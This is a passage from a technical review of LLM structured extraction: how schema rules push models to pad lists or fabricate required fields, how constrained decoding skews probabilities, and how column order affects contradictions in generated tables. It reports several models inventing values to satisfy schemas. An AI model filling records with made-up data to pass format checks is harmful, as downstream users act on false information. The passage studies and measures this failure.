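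The researchers decided before the experiment that the instruction to list the items should take priority over the schema. The instruction concerns the document at hand, while a developer writes the schema once for documents that nobody has seen yet. A short list is also accurate, whereas a padded list contains false data that passes every format check. If the schema's minimum count took priority, any filler would count as a correct answer, including invented entries.

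These are good reasons for a company that wants accurate data, though they remain a choice about what to call a failure. The measured change in list length does not depend on that choice. Several comparisons also indicate that the minimum causes the extra entries:

- Showing a maximum instead of a minimum hardly changed the share of lists that were too long.
- On documents that already had enough items, a minimum did not make the lists longer.
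- Where a model had returned the right number of entries with no count in the prompt, adding a minimum made 35.2 percent of its lists too long. Adding a maximum did so for 5.0 percent.
- When the prompt added that fewer items were fine, seven of the eight models wrote shorter lists than with the minimum alone.

The objection is stronger against PhantomFill's results with required fields. An enum without an escape value makes every schema-valid answer a fabrication, so the test mainly measures whether a model will break the format. A model that did would annoy many developers. GPT-5.5's 100 percent result reflects a fault in the schema as much as one in the model.

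However, obedience can't explain why most of the open models still made something up when the schema had an escape value that allowed an honest answer. A developer can edit the required-field schema to remove its conflict, but these models also need better training or a check on their output.

### What the fixes cost

Three lines of the ticket schema would change if a developer followed the advice in both studies:

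```json
"employee_id": {"type": ["string", "null"]},
"severity": {"enum": ["low", "medium", "high", "not_stated"]},
"affected_systems": {"type": "array", "items": {"type": "string"}}
```

The ID can now be null, the severity has an escape value, and the list of systems can be empty. The evidence suggests that these changes would remove most of the pressure on GPT-5.5 to guess.

The benefit of escape values varies a lot by model. Sonnet fabricated in 90 percent of the social media trials with or without them. Haiku's fabrication rate rose from zero with required fields to 58 percent with escape values, because it stopped refusing and filled in the record. Usman recommends measuring how often a particular model uses escape values before relying on them.

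Barali and Paudel's results are more encouraging for open models. When a minimum count was enforced, allowing "N/A" and telling the model to use it for missing information cut the share of overlong lists from 90.1 to 51.0 percent. The share fell from 85.6 to 29.9 percent for Gemma 4 31B but barely improved for the two smallest models. Ministral 3 14B had the largest drop, from 97.2 to 24.3 percent, but the share of true items it left out rose from 9.9 to 29.4 percent, so a model can also use an escape value too often.

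Removing the minimum left 34.5 percent of lists too long, compared with 51.0 percent when "N/A" was added to an enforced minimum. If the minimum has to stay in the prompt, a developer can add the line "If the document contains fewer than k, list all available ones." With that line, 31.0 percent of lists were too long, but the models left out 24.3 percent of true items, compared with 17.0 percent when the prompt gave no number. The line was also less effective for some larger models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K3 and Qwen3-235B still wrote longer lists with it than with no number.

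The right choice depends on whether omitted or extra items do more harm. Someone searching contracts for every possible liability may prefer an enforced minimum, which left out only 8.6 percent of the true items, and have a person delete the extra ones. A program that acts on each entry without review needs the shorter list. Automatic retries can undo a good choice, because sending a short list back with the validation error made padding much more common.

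Letting the model reason first did not help. When a minimum was shown, reasoning raised the share of Qwen3.5-9B's lists that were too long from 43–47 percent to 81–83 percent. Gemma 4 31B's share rose from 62 to 66 percent, with no clear change in average length. In about 88 percent of Qwen's padded outputs, a phrase search found a mention of the shortage of items in the reasoning before the list. In PhantomFill, Usman also set GPT-5.5 to a high level of reasoning but did not compare it with a lower setting.

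An escape value can also be hard to tell apart from a real answer. Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, had two OpenAI models from 2026 fill in 17 fields from hospital discharge notes, using the same schema with three differently worded prompts. The allowed values were "yes", "no" for something the note explicitly ruled out, and "not_documented" for something it didn't mention. For the smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, 68.6 percent of the disagreements between prompts were between "no" and "not_documented", and only 1.9 percent were between "yes" and "no".

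Murin had no human labels and so could not determine which answers were right. But in each conflict between "no" and "not_documented", at least one answer was wrong, because the model had either recorded a denial that was not in the note or missed one that was. For a doctor, "no allergies" and "nobody recorded any allergies" can lead to different decisions. Merging the two values removed the same 68.6 percent of the disagreements, and a developer who only needs to know whether the note confirms something could do this.

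Another option is to leave out fields that the task doesn't need. In *SilentProbe (2026)*, a test of models that call online services, one tool had twenty parameters, but the task needed only three. The models filled in 5.4 on average. Two models always filled in a parameter whose value they could not have known, while five others never did. When the schema included only the three relevant parameters, the problem disappeared.

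Service limits can make escape values harder to add to large schemas. Anthropic limits each request to 24 optional fields and 16 fields that combine types, such as string or null. If a schema is too complex, it advises developers to make fields required where possible and have Claude write a default value if a reasonable one exists. That works for a currency that is nearly always dollars, but an employee ID has no reasonable default. Adding "not_stated" to an enum avoids the limit on combined types because it is just another string on the list.

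## Constrained decoding: what it guarantees and what it distorts

When a schema doesn't allow an honest answer, enforcing it through software makes fabrication more common. Companies enforce schemas anyway because a program can't use a record that it can't parse. Constrained decoding prevents nearly all such records by changing the model's token probabilities, and researchers disagree about how much this reduces accuracy.

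### How masking works

The software first compiles the schema into rules that determine what may follow any piece of text. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested two common tools for this. Outlines compiles the schema into a *finite state machine*, a set of states with rules for which characters lead from one to the next. XGrammar compiles it into a *grammar*, a set of rules for building larger pieces of text from smaller ones.

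The model then writes the record one token at a time. Each step has five parts, much as *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes them:

1. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
2. A parser takes the text so far and returns every token that could still lead to a valid record.
3. The software sets the probability of all other tokens to zero. This is *masking*.
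4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to one again. This is *renormalising*.
5. It picks a token from the new probabilities and adds it to the text.

Let π(t | h) be the model's probability for token t after the text h, and let A(h) be the set of legal tokens. The software then picks from

q(t | h) = π(t | h) ÷ α(h) for legal tokens, and 0 for all others

where α(h) is the sum of π(t | h) over the legal tokens. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call α(h) the *feasible mass*. It is the share of the model's probability that the mask leaves standing.

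Token boundaries often don't match the boundaries between parts of a record. A long enum value may take several tokens, and a single token may combine a closing quotation mark with a comma. The software therefore has to work out which of many thousands of tokens are legal in each state. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) presents a tool that does much of this in advance. In Chavan's tests, XGrammar compiled a schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds and barely slowed the model. Outlines took 2 to 5 seconds on average, and 19.5 seconds for the most complex schema.

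If the software works properly, a finished record always meets the rules that the software compiled. The developers of the 2025 tool found that other tools often crashed or produced incorrect output. This guarantee is still stronger than that of the older JSON mode, which, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, makes valid JSON more likely but does not guarantee a particular schema.

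### When the right answer is not allowed

Suppose a company uses a model to record customers' moods. One message gives no hint of a mood, but the enum for `sentiment` accepts only "positive", "negative" and "mixed". For simplicity, assume each possible answer is one token.

| Answer | Model's probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| not stated | 94% | blocked |
| positive | 2% | 33% |
| negative | 1% | 17% |
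| mixed | 3% | 50% |

The three allowed values have a total probability, or feasible mass, of 0.06, and dividing 2, 1 and 3 percent by 0.06 gives the last column. If the software always takes the most probable token, it will write "mixed" every time. Masking adds no evidence for any of the three values. "Mixed" is still three times as probable as "negative", but both had very low probabilities before masking.

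Reddy and colleagues measure the distortion at each step with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, which is zero when the two are identical. For masking, the divergence is log(1/α), or about 4 bits in this example.

A developer who runs the model on their own hardware could log the feasible mass for each field and send the fields with low values to a person for review. But the feasible mass can also be low for harmless reasons. For example, a model that would normally open its reply with "Ok" gives a low probability to the opening brace of a JSON object, even if it has the right answer. None of the studies discussed here tests this method.

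Including an escape value in the enum would keep most of the model's probability on the allowed outputs only if the model gave that value's exact wording a high probability. Many of Usman's open models apparently did not.

### Why masking token by token skews the result

In the sentiment example, masking gives the same probabilities as asking the model again and again and throwing away every answer that is not on the list. That is the most anyone could ask of a method that leaves the model unchanged. For a whole output z, this ideal is the *conditional distribution*,

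p(z | valid) = p(z) ÷ P(valid)

where P(valid) is the total probability of all valid outputs. With outputs of more than one token, masking usually samples from something else. The software checks whether a token *could* lead to a valid output, but not how likely the model is to produce one from there.

Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, illustrate the difference with strings of five bits. The grammar accepts 00000 and any string that starts with 1. There are 16 strings of the second kind, so 17 of the 32 possible strings are valid. The model has no preferences and gives each of the 32 a probability of 1/32. The conditional distribution therefore gives each valid string

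(1/32) ÷ (17/32) = 1/17

Both 0 and 1 are legal as the first bit, so masking leaves each with its probability of 1/2. After a 0, the only legal continuation is four more zeros, and the software forces each of them. The string 00000 therefore comes out half of the time instead of one time in 17. The other 16 strings split the remaining half equally, at 1/32 each.

In general, the probability of a valid output z under masking is

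q(z) = p(z) ÷ (α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ)

where the αs are the feasible masses at each step. For 00000 they are 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/2, so q = (1/32) ÷ (1/16) = 1/2. For a string that starts with 1, they are all 1. The conditional distribution divides the probability of every valid output by the same number, while masking divides each by its own. It gives the largest boost to the outputs on which the software had to overrule the model most.

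Constrained decoding can put a false value in a record. Suppose the IT ticket schema had an enum for the affected system that allowed only "shared printer" and "file server". Marta wrote that she couldn't open the shared drive, so the model gives a 90 percent probability to "shared" and 10 percent to "file". After "shared", it gives 99 percent to "drive" and 1 percent to "printer". After "file", it gives 100 percent to "server".

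Both first words are legal, so the software picks "shared" nine times out of ten. Only "printer" can follow, so Marta's ticket ends up reporting a broken printer. Without the constraint, the model would write "shared printer" with a probability of 0.9 percent and "file server" with a probability of 10 percent. Sampling from the conditional distribution, which keeps only the legal outputs and rescales their probabilities, would produce the much more sensible "file server" 92 percent of the time. Always taking the most probable legal token would be even worse than sampling one token at a time under the constraint, because it would produce "shared printer" every time.

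### Correcting the probabilities

The simplest way to sample from the conditional distribution is to let the model write freely and discard invalid outputs, but this takes far too long when valid outputs are rare. The exact alternative is to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing freely from there, would produce a valid output. According to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), Park and colleagues introduced this idea in 2024 and called the chance of a valid output *expected future grammaticality*. Their approach is called *grammar-aligned decoding*.

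In the five-bit example, the chance that the remaining bits satisfy the constraint is 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1. The weights for the first bit are 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32 and 1/2 × 1 = 16/32. Renormalising gives the correct probabilities, 1/17 and 16/17.

Summing over all possible continuations is infeasible for a real grammar, so Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, estimates the chance by trial and error. As *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains, ASAp generates an output and, if the output is invalid, subtracts its probability from the tokens that led to it and tries again. The estimates approach the right values over time, but ASAp has to generate each invalid output before it can avoid it. According to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, ASAp takes thousands of samples to start converging.

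SHIM, a tool by Özgü and colleagues, does the estimating in advance. It collects 1,000 outputs that the large model wrote without a mask, labels each one valid or invalid, and trains a small statistical model to predict the label from the parser's state, the partly written word and the next token. The training takes at most five minutes per grammar. While the large model writes, SHIM multiplies the probability of each legal token by the small model's prediction.

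They tested SHIM with Mistral 7B, an open model from 2023, on 14 small grammars for formulas about binary numbers. The KL divergence from the conditional distribution averaged about 0.16 for plain masking and 0.04 for the simpler version of SHIM, which beat masking on 12 of the 14 grammars. SHIM took 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for masking. ASAp took 16.6 seconds and had an average divergence of 0.35, worse than masking, though they had to stop it after 100 samples per grammar. SHIM was also closer than masking to the conditional distribution on three of four database queries.

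These figures measure how closely the output follows the model's own probabilities. Özgü and colleagues did not report whether the formulas and queries were correct or test JSON records. Even a perfect correction would not help with the sentiment field. All three legal values lead to a valid record, so their probabilities would stay at 33, 17 and 50 percent.

Another option is to change the model. Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026), in *GrammarRL*, used reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries out answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. The method needs no correct answers. For each input, the model writes several outputs under the mask, and a frozen copy of the original model scores them in two ways:

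- The *direct* score is higher if the output is probable given the input. It uses the original probabilities without renormalising, so an output that only the mask made probable scores badly.
- The *reverse* score is higher if the input is probable given the output. This penalizes vague outputs that fit almost any input.

Tuccio and colleagues tested Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on three tasks, two of which produced JSON. The training raised scores by an average of 9.8 points compared with masking and always taking the most probable token. On a task that sorted names into fields for people, organizations, places and other names, F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.58 for the smallest model and from 0.75 to 0.79 for the largest.

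*Beam search*, an older method that keeps several partial outputs in play and picks the most probable, reached 0.86 on the same task with the largest model and no training. It takes more computation each time the model runs, whereas the new method needs retraining whenever the grammar changes. Retraining could be practical for a company with one fixed schema and millions of documents, but not for one whose customers write their own schemas.

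### Writing a draft first

Reddy and colleagues change only the prompt, leaving the model and the mask as they are. In *draft-conditioned constrained decoding*, the model first writes an answer in any form, then writes the record under the mask with this draft in its prompt. The draft makes the right value, the brackets and the field names more probable, so the feasible mass rises and the mask removes less probability.

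In one of their examples, the model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and fill in a record with a single field, `answer`. Under masking alone it wrote 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, not x. With a draft it wrote the correct answer, 14.

The tests covered mathematics and formal logic and used six Llama and Qwen models from 2024, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. An answer counted only if it was correct and valid. The draft raised the average score across all models and tests from 32.9 to 43.5 percent. On a set of school maths problems, the smallest model's score rose from 15 to 39 percent and the largest model's from 86 to 95 percent.

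If the developer can generate several drafts, the software can choose the one with the highest product of feasible masses or take a majority vote. With 13 drafts, the average score on the school problems was 83 percent, compared with 78 percent for a single draft. Voting among 13 records written under the mask without drafts reached only 73 percent.

The drawback is that the model runs twice. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version that needs only one pass. The model reasons freely until it writes a special trigger token, and the software then switches on the mask.

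It isn't clear how much of the improvement from drafts comes from a higher feasible mass. A draft also gives the model room to work through a problem, which it lacks when it has to fill in `answer` straight away. Giving the masked model a reasoning field would have separated the two effects. A draft can't make up for a missing escape value, because the mask would still force one of the three moods into the record.

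### What enforcement does to values

Chavan tested five small open models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) on 14 tasks, such as reading a receipt or calling other software, and measured the form and content of the records separately. Without enforcement, the share of valid records ranged from 79 to 100 percent across models, and with either Outlines or XGrammar it rose to 100 percent for all of them.

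Enforcement also improved some of the content. On the receipt task, two models had written prices as strings, such as "4.98" or "$4.98", where the schema required numbers. Enforcement fixed this and raised their content score from 0 to 1. The models had already extracted the correct prices, so the mask only had to correct the type.

Another task asked for two actions, a web search and an email. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, returned only the search and scored 0.2 with or without enforcement. The schema required at least one action, so the search alone was valid. Chavan suggests a draft might have included both actions but did not test this.

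Llama-3.2-1B returned both actions under XGrammar and got full marks, because the score checked only that the required fields were present. However, the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5.". Chavan calls this a "hollow rescue".

These results come from one run each of 14 tasks written by one person, so they are more useful as illustrations than as estimates. They are consistent with what Tenckhoff and colleagues found on a larger scale: enforcement removed nearly all the outright failures, but slightly fewer records were completely correct.

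Singh and colleagues made the comparison with larger models on their 115 meeting transcripts. Both runs included the schema in the prompt, and in the second the provider also enforced it. The last column of this table is value accuracy divided by the share of valid records.

| Model | Schema-valid records | Value accuracy | Value accuracy in valid records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86.0% → 95.6% | 23.7% → 27.0% | 27.6% → 28.2% |
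| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 77.3% → 86.9% | 19.0% → 21.2% | 24.6% → 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% → 80.8% | 18.0% → 17.3% | 20.7% → 21.4% |

Value accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points, almost entirely because the number of valid records changed. Among valid records, values were about as accurate as before. This is what we would expect if enforcement corrects a record's format without affecting its values, though 115 records are too few to detect a small effect.

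About seven fewer of GPT-5.4's records were valid with enforcement than without. This is odd, and Singh and colleagues do not explain it.

### Whether formats lower accuracy

The argument about accuracy began when *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested several now outdated models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B. On maths problems and word puzzles, the models tended to do worse as the format rules got stricter. JSON mode usually scored lowest and free text highest. When a model answered in free text and then converted its answer to the required format, it did nearly as well as with free text alone.

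One cause was the order of the fields. In a puzzle that asks for the last letter of each of several names, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always put the `answer` field before the `reason` field, so it generated the answer before any of the reasoning. But on tasks with a fixed set of answers, such as choosing among 49 diagnoses, JSON mode often matched or beat free text. Tam and colleagues suggest that limiting the possible answers prevents some errors.

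In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt disputed the findings on behalf of .txt, the company that makes Outlines and has an obvious interest in the outcome. He objected that the free-text and JSON prompts differed. One JSON prompt included an instruction to use "the tool" but didn't name a tool, mention JSON or give a schema. He also criticized the use of a second language model to find the answers in the free text. On one set of stored replies, the score was 57 percent when that model found the answers and 61 percent when a few hand-written search patterns were used instead.

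Kurt then reran three of the tasks with Llama 3 8B, using better prompts and a JSON format that put a reasoning field before the answer. Structured output scored slightly higher on all three, with 78 percent against 77 on maths, 77 against 73 on last letters and 44 against 41 on tracking objects. The last-letters task had 150 questions, so the four-point lead is about six questions. These results are good evidence that structured output doesn't greatly reduce performance, but they only weakly support his claim that it improves performance.

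Later results were mixed. *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini’s structured outputs* (2024), a rerun prompted by the dispute, reports losses on some tasks for GPT-4o-mini and less clear results for Gemini 1.5 Flash. *The Hidden Cost of Structure* (Schall and de Melo, 2025) compared 11 models and found that constrained decoding often helped base models but often made instruction-tuned models less accurate on generation tasks. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites Ray, who found that strict enforcement reduced performance by up to 8.7 percentage points, and Yuan and colleagues, who found no causal effect of the format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

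*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested where the loss comes from by giving models the same prompt, including the request for a format, with and without the mask. Any loss without the mask must come from the prompt. The tests covered four formats, including JSON, and tasks in competition maths, graduate-level science, logic puzzles and writing.

For six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, asking for a format lowered scores on the three reasoning tasks by 3.9 points on average, and adding the mask lowered them by another 1.6. Of the 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a clear effect, and 36 of these already showed it without the mask. The mask raised the share of replies in the right format from 56 to 92 percent but did not make the answers more accurate.

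Reddy and colleagues ran nearly the same comparison and reached the opposite conclusion. Both teams used the same 500 competition problems, so their results can be compared directly. The second and third rows below give Lee and colleagues' average results for each model, and the last row gives Reddy and colleagues' average.

| Test | Points lost from asking for the format | Further points lost from the mask |
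|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, all formats, three reasoning tasks | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| Lee and colleagues, JSON, three reasoning tasks | 5.1 | 2.1 |
| Lee and colleagues, JSON, competition maths | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| Reddy and colleagues, competition maths | 3.1 | 19.7 |

The teams used different models, but the gap most likely comes from their schemas. Lee and colleagues' formats have a field for reasoning before the answer, while the schema in Reddy and colleagues' example has only a field for the answer. If the prompt merely asks for such a record, a model can still work through the problem first, and in this comparison a correct answer counted in any form. But the mask forces the model to answer immediately. If this explanation is right, most of the 19.7-point loss comes from leaving out the reasoning, and only a small part comes from skewed probabilities.

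This explanation has some theoretical support. Lee and colleagues cite a proof by Banerjee and colleagues that a model limited to a finite set of outputs, with no tokens for reasoning, can solve only problems simple enough for a circuit of fixed depth. The explanation also fits GPT-3.5's tendency to answer first and Kurt's better results with a reasoning field, but nobody has confirmed it by running both schemas on the same models.

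A reasoning field doesn't remove the loss entirely, since Lee and colleagues' models lost accuracy despite having one. They found that 71 percent of the structured answers were shorter than the free ones, typically by about 160 tokens. Right answers turned into wrong ones most often where the length had changed most. Separating the reasoning from the record worked better:

- Answering freely and reformatting in a second pass clearly helped in 42 of the 72 combinations and did harm in 2.
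- Letting the model think before it started on the record helped in 43 and did harm in 11.

Newer closed models mostly did not have this problem. GPT-5-nano, from 2025, still lost about 5 points without the mask, but Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano lost nothing on average. With the mask on and JSON as the format, those three did about as well as they did with free text, or better. GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy dropped sharply only when the software enforced a format other than JSON. In XML, its accuracy on the maths problems fell by 59 points, and it filled answer fields with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Lee and colleagues think its training for structured output covered only JSON.

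Most of these tests involve hard reasoning. Lee and colleagues expect smaller effects in simple extraction, and Singh and colleagues' figures agree with that. But a field that the model has to work out, such as the total of several invoices, is closer to the maths problems.

For fields like these, a developer can add a `reasoning` field to the schema before the fields that depend on it. Anthropic's service puts optional fields last, so there the `reasoning` field also has to be required. A second pass is safer for small open models but roughly doubles the number of tokens. Neither measure makes up for a bad rule in the schema, since reasoning did not stop models from padding their lists in Barali and Paudel's tests.

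## Why generated table rows contradict themselves

Constrained decoding can keep an invented state out of a table, but with an ordinary schema it can't stop a model from pairing a city with the wrong state. How often this happens depends on how the model learned the table, including the order in which it writes the columns.

### From rows to sentences and back

*Language Models are Realistic Tabular Data Generators* (Borisov, Seßler and colleagues, 2022) introduced GReaT, which most of the later studies in this section build on or use for comparison. As is usual, GReaT further trains a language model on rows written as text, such as "Age is 39, Education is Bachelors, Occupation is Adm-clerical", but it first shuffles the columns separately for each row. The paper used versions of GPT-2, released by OpenAI in 2019, with 82 million and 355 million parameters. To generate a new row, the software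 gives the model a beginning, such as a column name and value, and the model completes the sentence.

Shuffling the column order during training lets a model start from any column, so a user can set education to a master's degree and age to 59 and have the model fill in the rest. This is useful for replacing missing values or adding rows for a rare group.

Fewer than 1 percent of the generated rows failed the format check, and the software discarded them. Some contained invented categories such as "Adm-managerial", a blend of "Adm-clerical" and "Exec-managerial". An enum with constrained decoding would block that value. *A Comprehensive Survey of Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a child whose marital status is "married". Neither an enum nor the format check would catch this error, because the age and the status are both valid on their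 own.

### Tables from a prompt alone

Newer models can produce a table without further training. Some methods put example rows in the prompt, while others supply only a description. *Zero-shot generation of synthetic neurosurgical data with large language models* (2025) gave GPT-4o the column names, summary statistics and a correlation for a group of 139 patients, but no patient data. The study asked for a spreadsheet of 139 new patients with 16 columns and repeated the request in ten separate sessions.

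*Generative adversarial networks vs large language models* (2025) compared GPT-4o with CTGAN, a 2019 generator that trains two neural networks against each other. GPT-4o matched the averages and correlations between pairs of columns more closely. CTGAN ran without tuning, which made it easier to beat. More importantly, averages and correlations describe whole columns, so a table can match both and still contain impossible rows.

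A chatbot has to run a program to create a spreadsheet file, so GPT-4o may have used code to sample the spreadsheets' numbers instead of writing each row token by token. The rows would then follow only the rules that GPT-4o wrote into the program.

*A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) concludes that prompting for rows without constraints, or with the columns in an arbitrary order, often breaks functional dependencies. Such a prompt may leave out information the model needs. A model has probably learned in training that Austin is in Texas, but it can't work out from summary statistics which product code belongs to which department of a particular company. All three works predate the models of late 2026, so they don't show how often those models make such mistakes.

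### Does the order of the columns matter?

Suppose a customer table has 1,000 cities, 20 in each of 50 states, all equally common and all with different names. A model can write the city first or the state first. By the chain rule of probability, both orders give the same result:

P(city, state) = P(city) × P(state | city) = P(state) × P(city | state)

The probability of a row with Austin and Texas is 0.1 percent whether the model generates the city first (1/1,000 × 1) or the state first (1/50 × 1/20). For Boston and Texas, it is zero in either order. The order makes no difference to the exact probabilities for any number of columns, so it matters only because models learn those probabilities with errors.

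The two orders even require a model to learn the same number of frequencies. If it generates the city first, it must learn 999 city frequencies, since the last one follows from the others, and the city then determines the state. If it generates the state first, it must learn 49 state frequencies and 19 city frequencies for each of the 50 states, which also makes 999. But different mistakes lead to contradictions in the two orders.

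When the city comes before the state, a single training row that contains Austin and Texas is enough to show which state goes with Austin. If the model wrongly estimates how common Austin is, the table has too many or too few customers there, but every row is still possible.

If the model generates the state first, it must then choose only cities in that state and choose each with the right frequency. A single training row shows that Austin is in Texas, but not that it should appear in 5 percent of Texas rows. Estimating that share with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 475 rows from Texas. The model also has to learn to give no probability to the 980 cities in other states.

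Column order also affects how easily software can remove the remaining errors. Suppose the model gives correct answers 90 percent of the probability when it fills the second column. Random sampling then makes 10 percent of rows contradictory in either order. If the city comes first, the software can remove these errors without losing valid variety by always taking the most probable state, because each city has only one correct state. If the state comes first, the 20 correct cities have about 4.5 percent each. Always taking the most probable city would put every Texan customer in the same place, so the software has to keep sampling and accept some contradictions.

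GReaT's shuffling makes the model learn to predict in both directions, and from many other combinations of columns. In a table with 10 columns, a fixed order requires 10 kinds of prediction, one for each column given those before it. With random orders, any subset of the other nine columns can come before a given column, so there are 2⁹ = 512 kinds of prediction for each column and 5,120 in all.

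Borisov and colleagues tested their smaller model on four datasets, with and without shuffling the column order. On three of them, the rows generated without shuffling were better for training a program to predict one column from the others. Results were mixed on a second test, which measured how easily a program could tell generated rows from real ones. *Privately generating tabular data using language models* (2023) also found that a fixed order worked better than a random one. It suggests that a fixed order lets the model concentrate on a few precise dependencies, but also that the original order may have been a good one.

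*Democratizing Tabular Data Access with an Open–Source Synthetic–Data SDK* (2025) describes a toolkit, built on a small model made for tables, that supports either a fixed or a flexible column order. A fixed order can make the data more accurate, but the trained model can then no longer start from whichever columns the user chooses.

### Ordering columns by what determines them

Xu, Yousuf and colleagues (2024), in *Why LLMs Are Bad at Synthetic Table Generation*, replaced the random column order with one based on functional dependencies, in which some columns determine others. Their method, PAFT (permutation-aided fine-tuning), finds these dependencies with an existing algorithm, represents them as a graph, and sorts the columns so that the order violates as few dependencies as possible. If several columns depend on each other in a circle, it keeps them together and orders them arbitrarily.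 It then trains the language model on rows in this one order.

When a single column determines another, PAFT puts the determining column first. For example, it writes the state before the state bird. When several columns together determine another, PAFT puts the determined column first. Latitude and longitude together determine the state, so it writes the state before them.

This looks like the opposite of the advice to put the city first. The difference is probably that cities repeat, so the model can memorize which state each one is in, whereas exact coordinates rarely repeat. A model that writes the coordinates first has to work out which side of a border they fall on, while one that writes the state first only has to choose a point inside it.

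The tests used six real datasets and compared PAFT with GReaT, CTGAN, the related generator CopulaGAN, and TabSyn, a *diffusion model* trained to turn random noise into rows. PAFT and GReaT used the same small version of GPT-2. On a dataset of places in the United States, 8.2 percent of GReaT's rows and 2.9 percent of PAFT's had coordinates outside the state listed in the row.

The error rate varies widely between states. GReaT broke the rule in 0.5 percent of rows for Colorado and 22.3 percent for West Virginia, while PAFT's rates were 0 and 3.4 percent. Colorado is nearly a rectangle, so almost any latitude in its range is valid with any longitude in its range. West Virginia has an irregular border, so the valid latitudes depend much more on the longitude.

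These results show that PAFT's order is better than shuffling, but not how much of the improvement comes from following the dependencies, because any fixed order might have helped. A comparison with a fixed but badly chosen order would separate the effect of following the dependencies from the effect of fixing the order.

Xu, Yousuf and colleagues also argue that newer language models don't remove the need for PAFT. They estimate that fine-tuning GPT-4 on 50,000 short rows would cost about $300, and they cite a survey that found GPT-4 tended to lose the rare values at the ends of a column's range. The price is a reason to use a small model, but it isn't evidence that a large one would contradict itself as often.

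### Guiding the model's attention

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Features Deserve Attention*, kept GReaT's random order but changed the model. When a language model generates a customer's state, it should give most of its attention to the city and little to the customer's age, but it isn't directly trained to do this. Their method, GraDe, adds a small network that learns to score how relevant each token is to every other token, from 0 to 1, and uses these scores to adjust the model's attention.

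The training then pursues three goals, combined in one formula:

L = L_LM + λ_sparse × L_sparse + λ_FD × L_FD

The first term rewards predicting the next token, as usual. The second penalises the model for treating too many tokens as relevant. The third penalises it for connecting two columns only weakly when one determines the other. The two λs weight the second and third terms. An existing algorithm finds the dependencies in the data beforehand, so GraDe can miss a real rule or learn one that holds only by chance.

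It is unclear exactly how the published method adjusts attention scores. The paper gives the adjusted score as a × log(w + ε), where a is the original score, w is the relevance and ε is a tiny constant. It states that a relevance near 1 leaves the score unchanged, but the logarithm of 1 is zero, so the printed formula would reduce the score to nearly zero. Adding the logarithm instead of multiplying by it would have the effect the paper describes.

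The tests used five datasets with 5 to 30 columns and the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. This table gives the share of generated rows that broke each of three rules in the two studies. The last column gives the results for PAFT in the first study and GraDe in the second.

| Study | Rule | CTGAN | TabSyn | GReaT | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu, Yousuf and colleagues | Coordinates lie in the stated state | 99.2% | 21.5% | 8.2% | 2.9% |
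| Xu, Yousuf and colleagues | Coordinates lie in California | 47.6% | 8.8% | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Xu, Yousuf and colleagues | Education level matches its code | 83.9% | 1.4% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Zhang, Yang and colleagues | Coordinates lie in the stated state | 21.1% | 4.2% | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| Zhang, Yang and colleagues | Coordinates lie in California | 32.9% | 8.3% | 3.5% | 2.6% |
| Zhang, Yang and colleagues | Education level matches its code | 20.6% | 0.0% | 0.15% | 0.08% |

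Both methods broke the rules less often than GReaT. But the older generators' results differ so much between the studies that the table is not good evidence that GraDe is better than PAFT. CTGAN, for example, broke the first rule in 99 percent of rows in one study and 21 percent in the other. Zhang, Yang and colleagues also did not include PAFT among their baselines.

GraDe's improvement is also small in absolute terms, from an average of 1.88 percent to 1.12 percent. A lighter version, which trains only the new attention parts, averaged 1.73 percent, too close to GReaT to count as an improvement. When the researchers removed the term for functional dependencies, they measured how useful the generated data was for training other programs, not how many rules it broke, so it is uncertain how much that term reduces contradictions.

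All these fine-tuning results come from versions of GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. Researchers are still looking for a better way to handle order. *TabFORGE* (2026) argues that any imposed order can bias a table generator and conflict with how the columns influence each other. *OrderGPT* (2026) lets a model learn one order from the data and then keeps it fixed. On ordinary text, the model learned an order close to left to right and predicted the text better than comparable models trained on random orders. That is encouraging, but the result may not carry over to tables, which may have no natural order.

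A developer can also repair the rows after generation, without changing the generator, as in *Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents* (2026).

### Realistic columns and impossible rows

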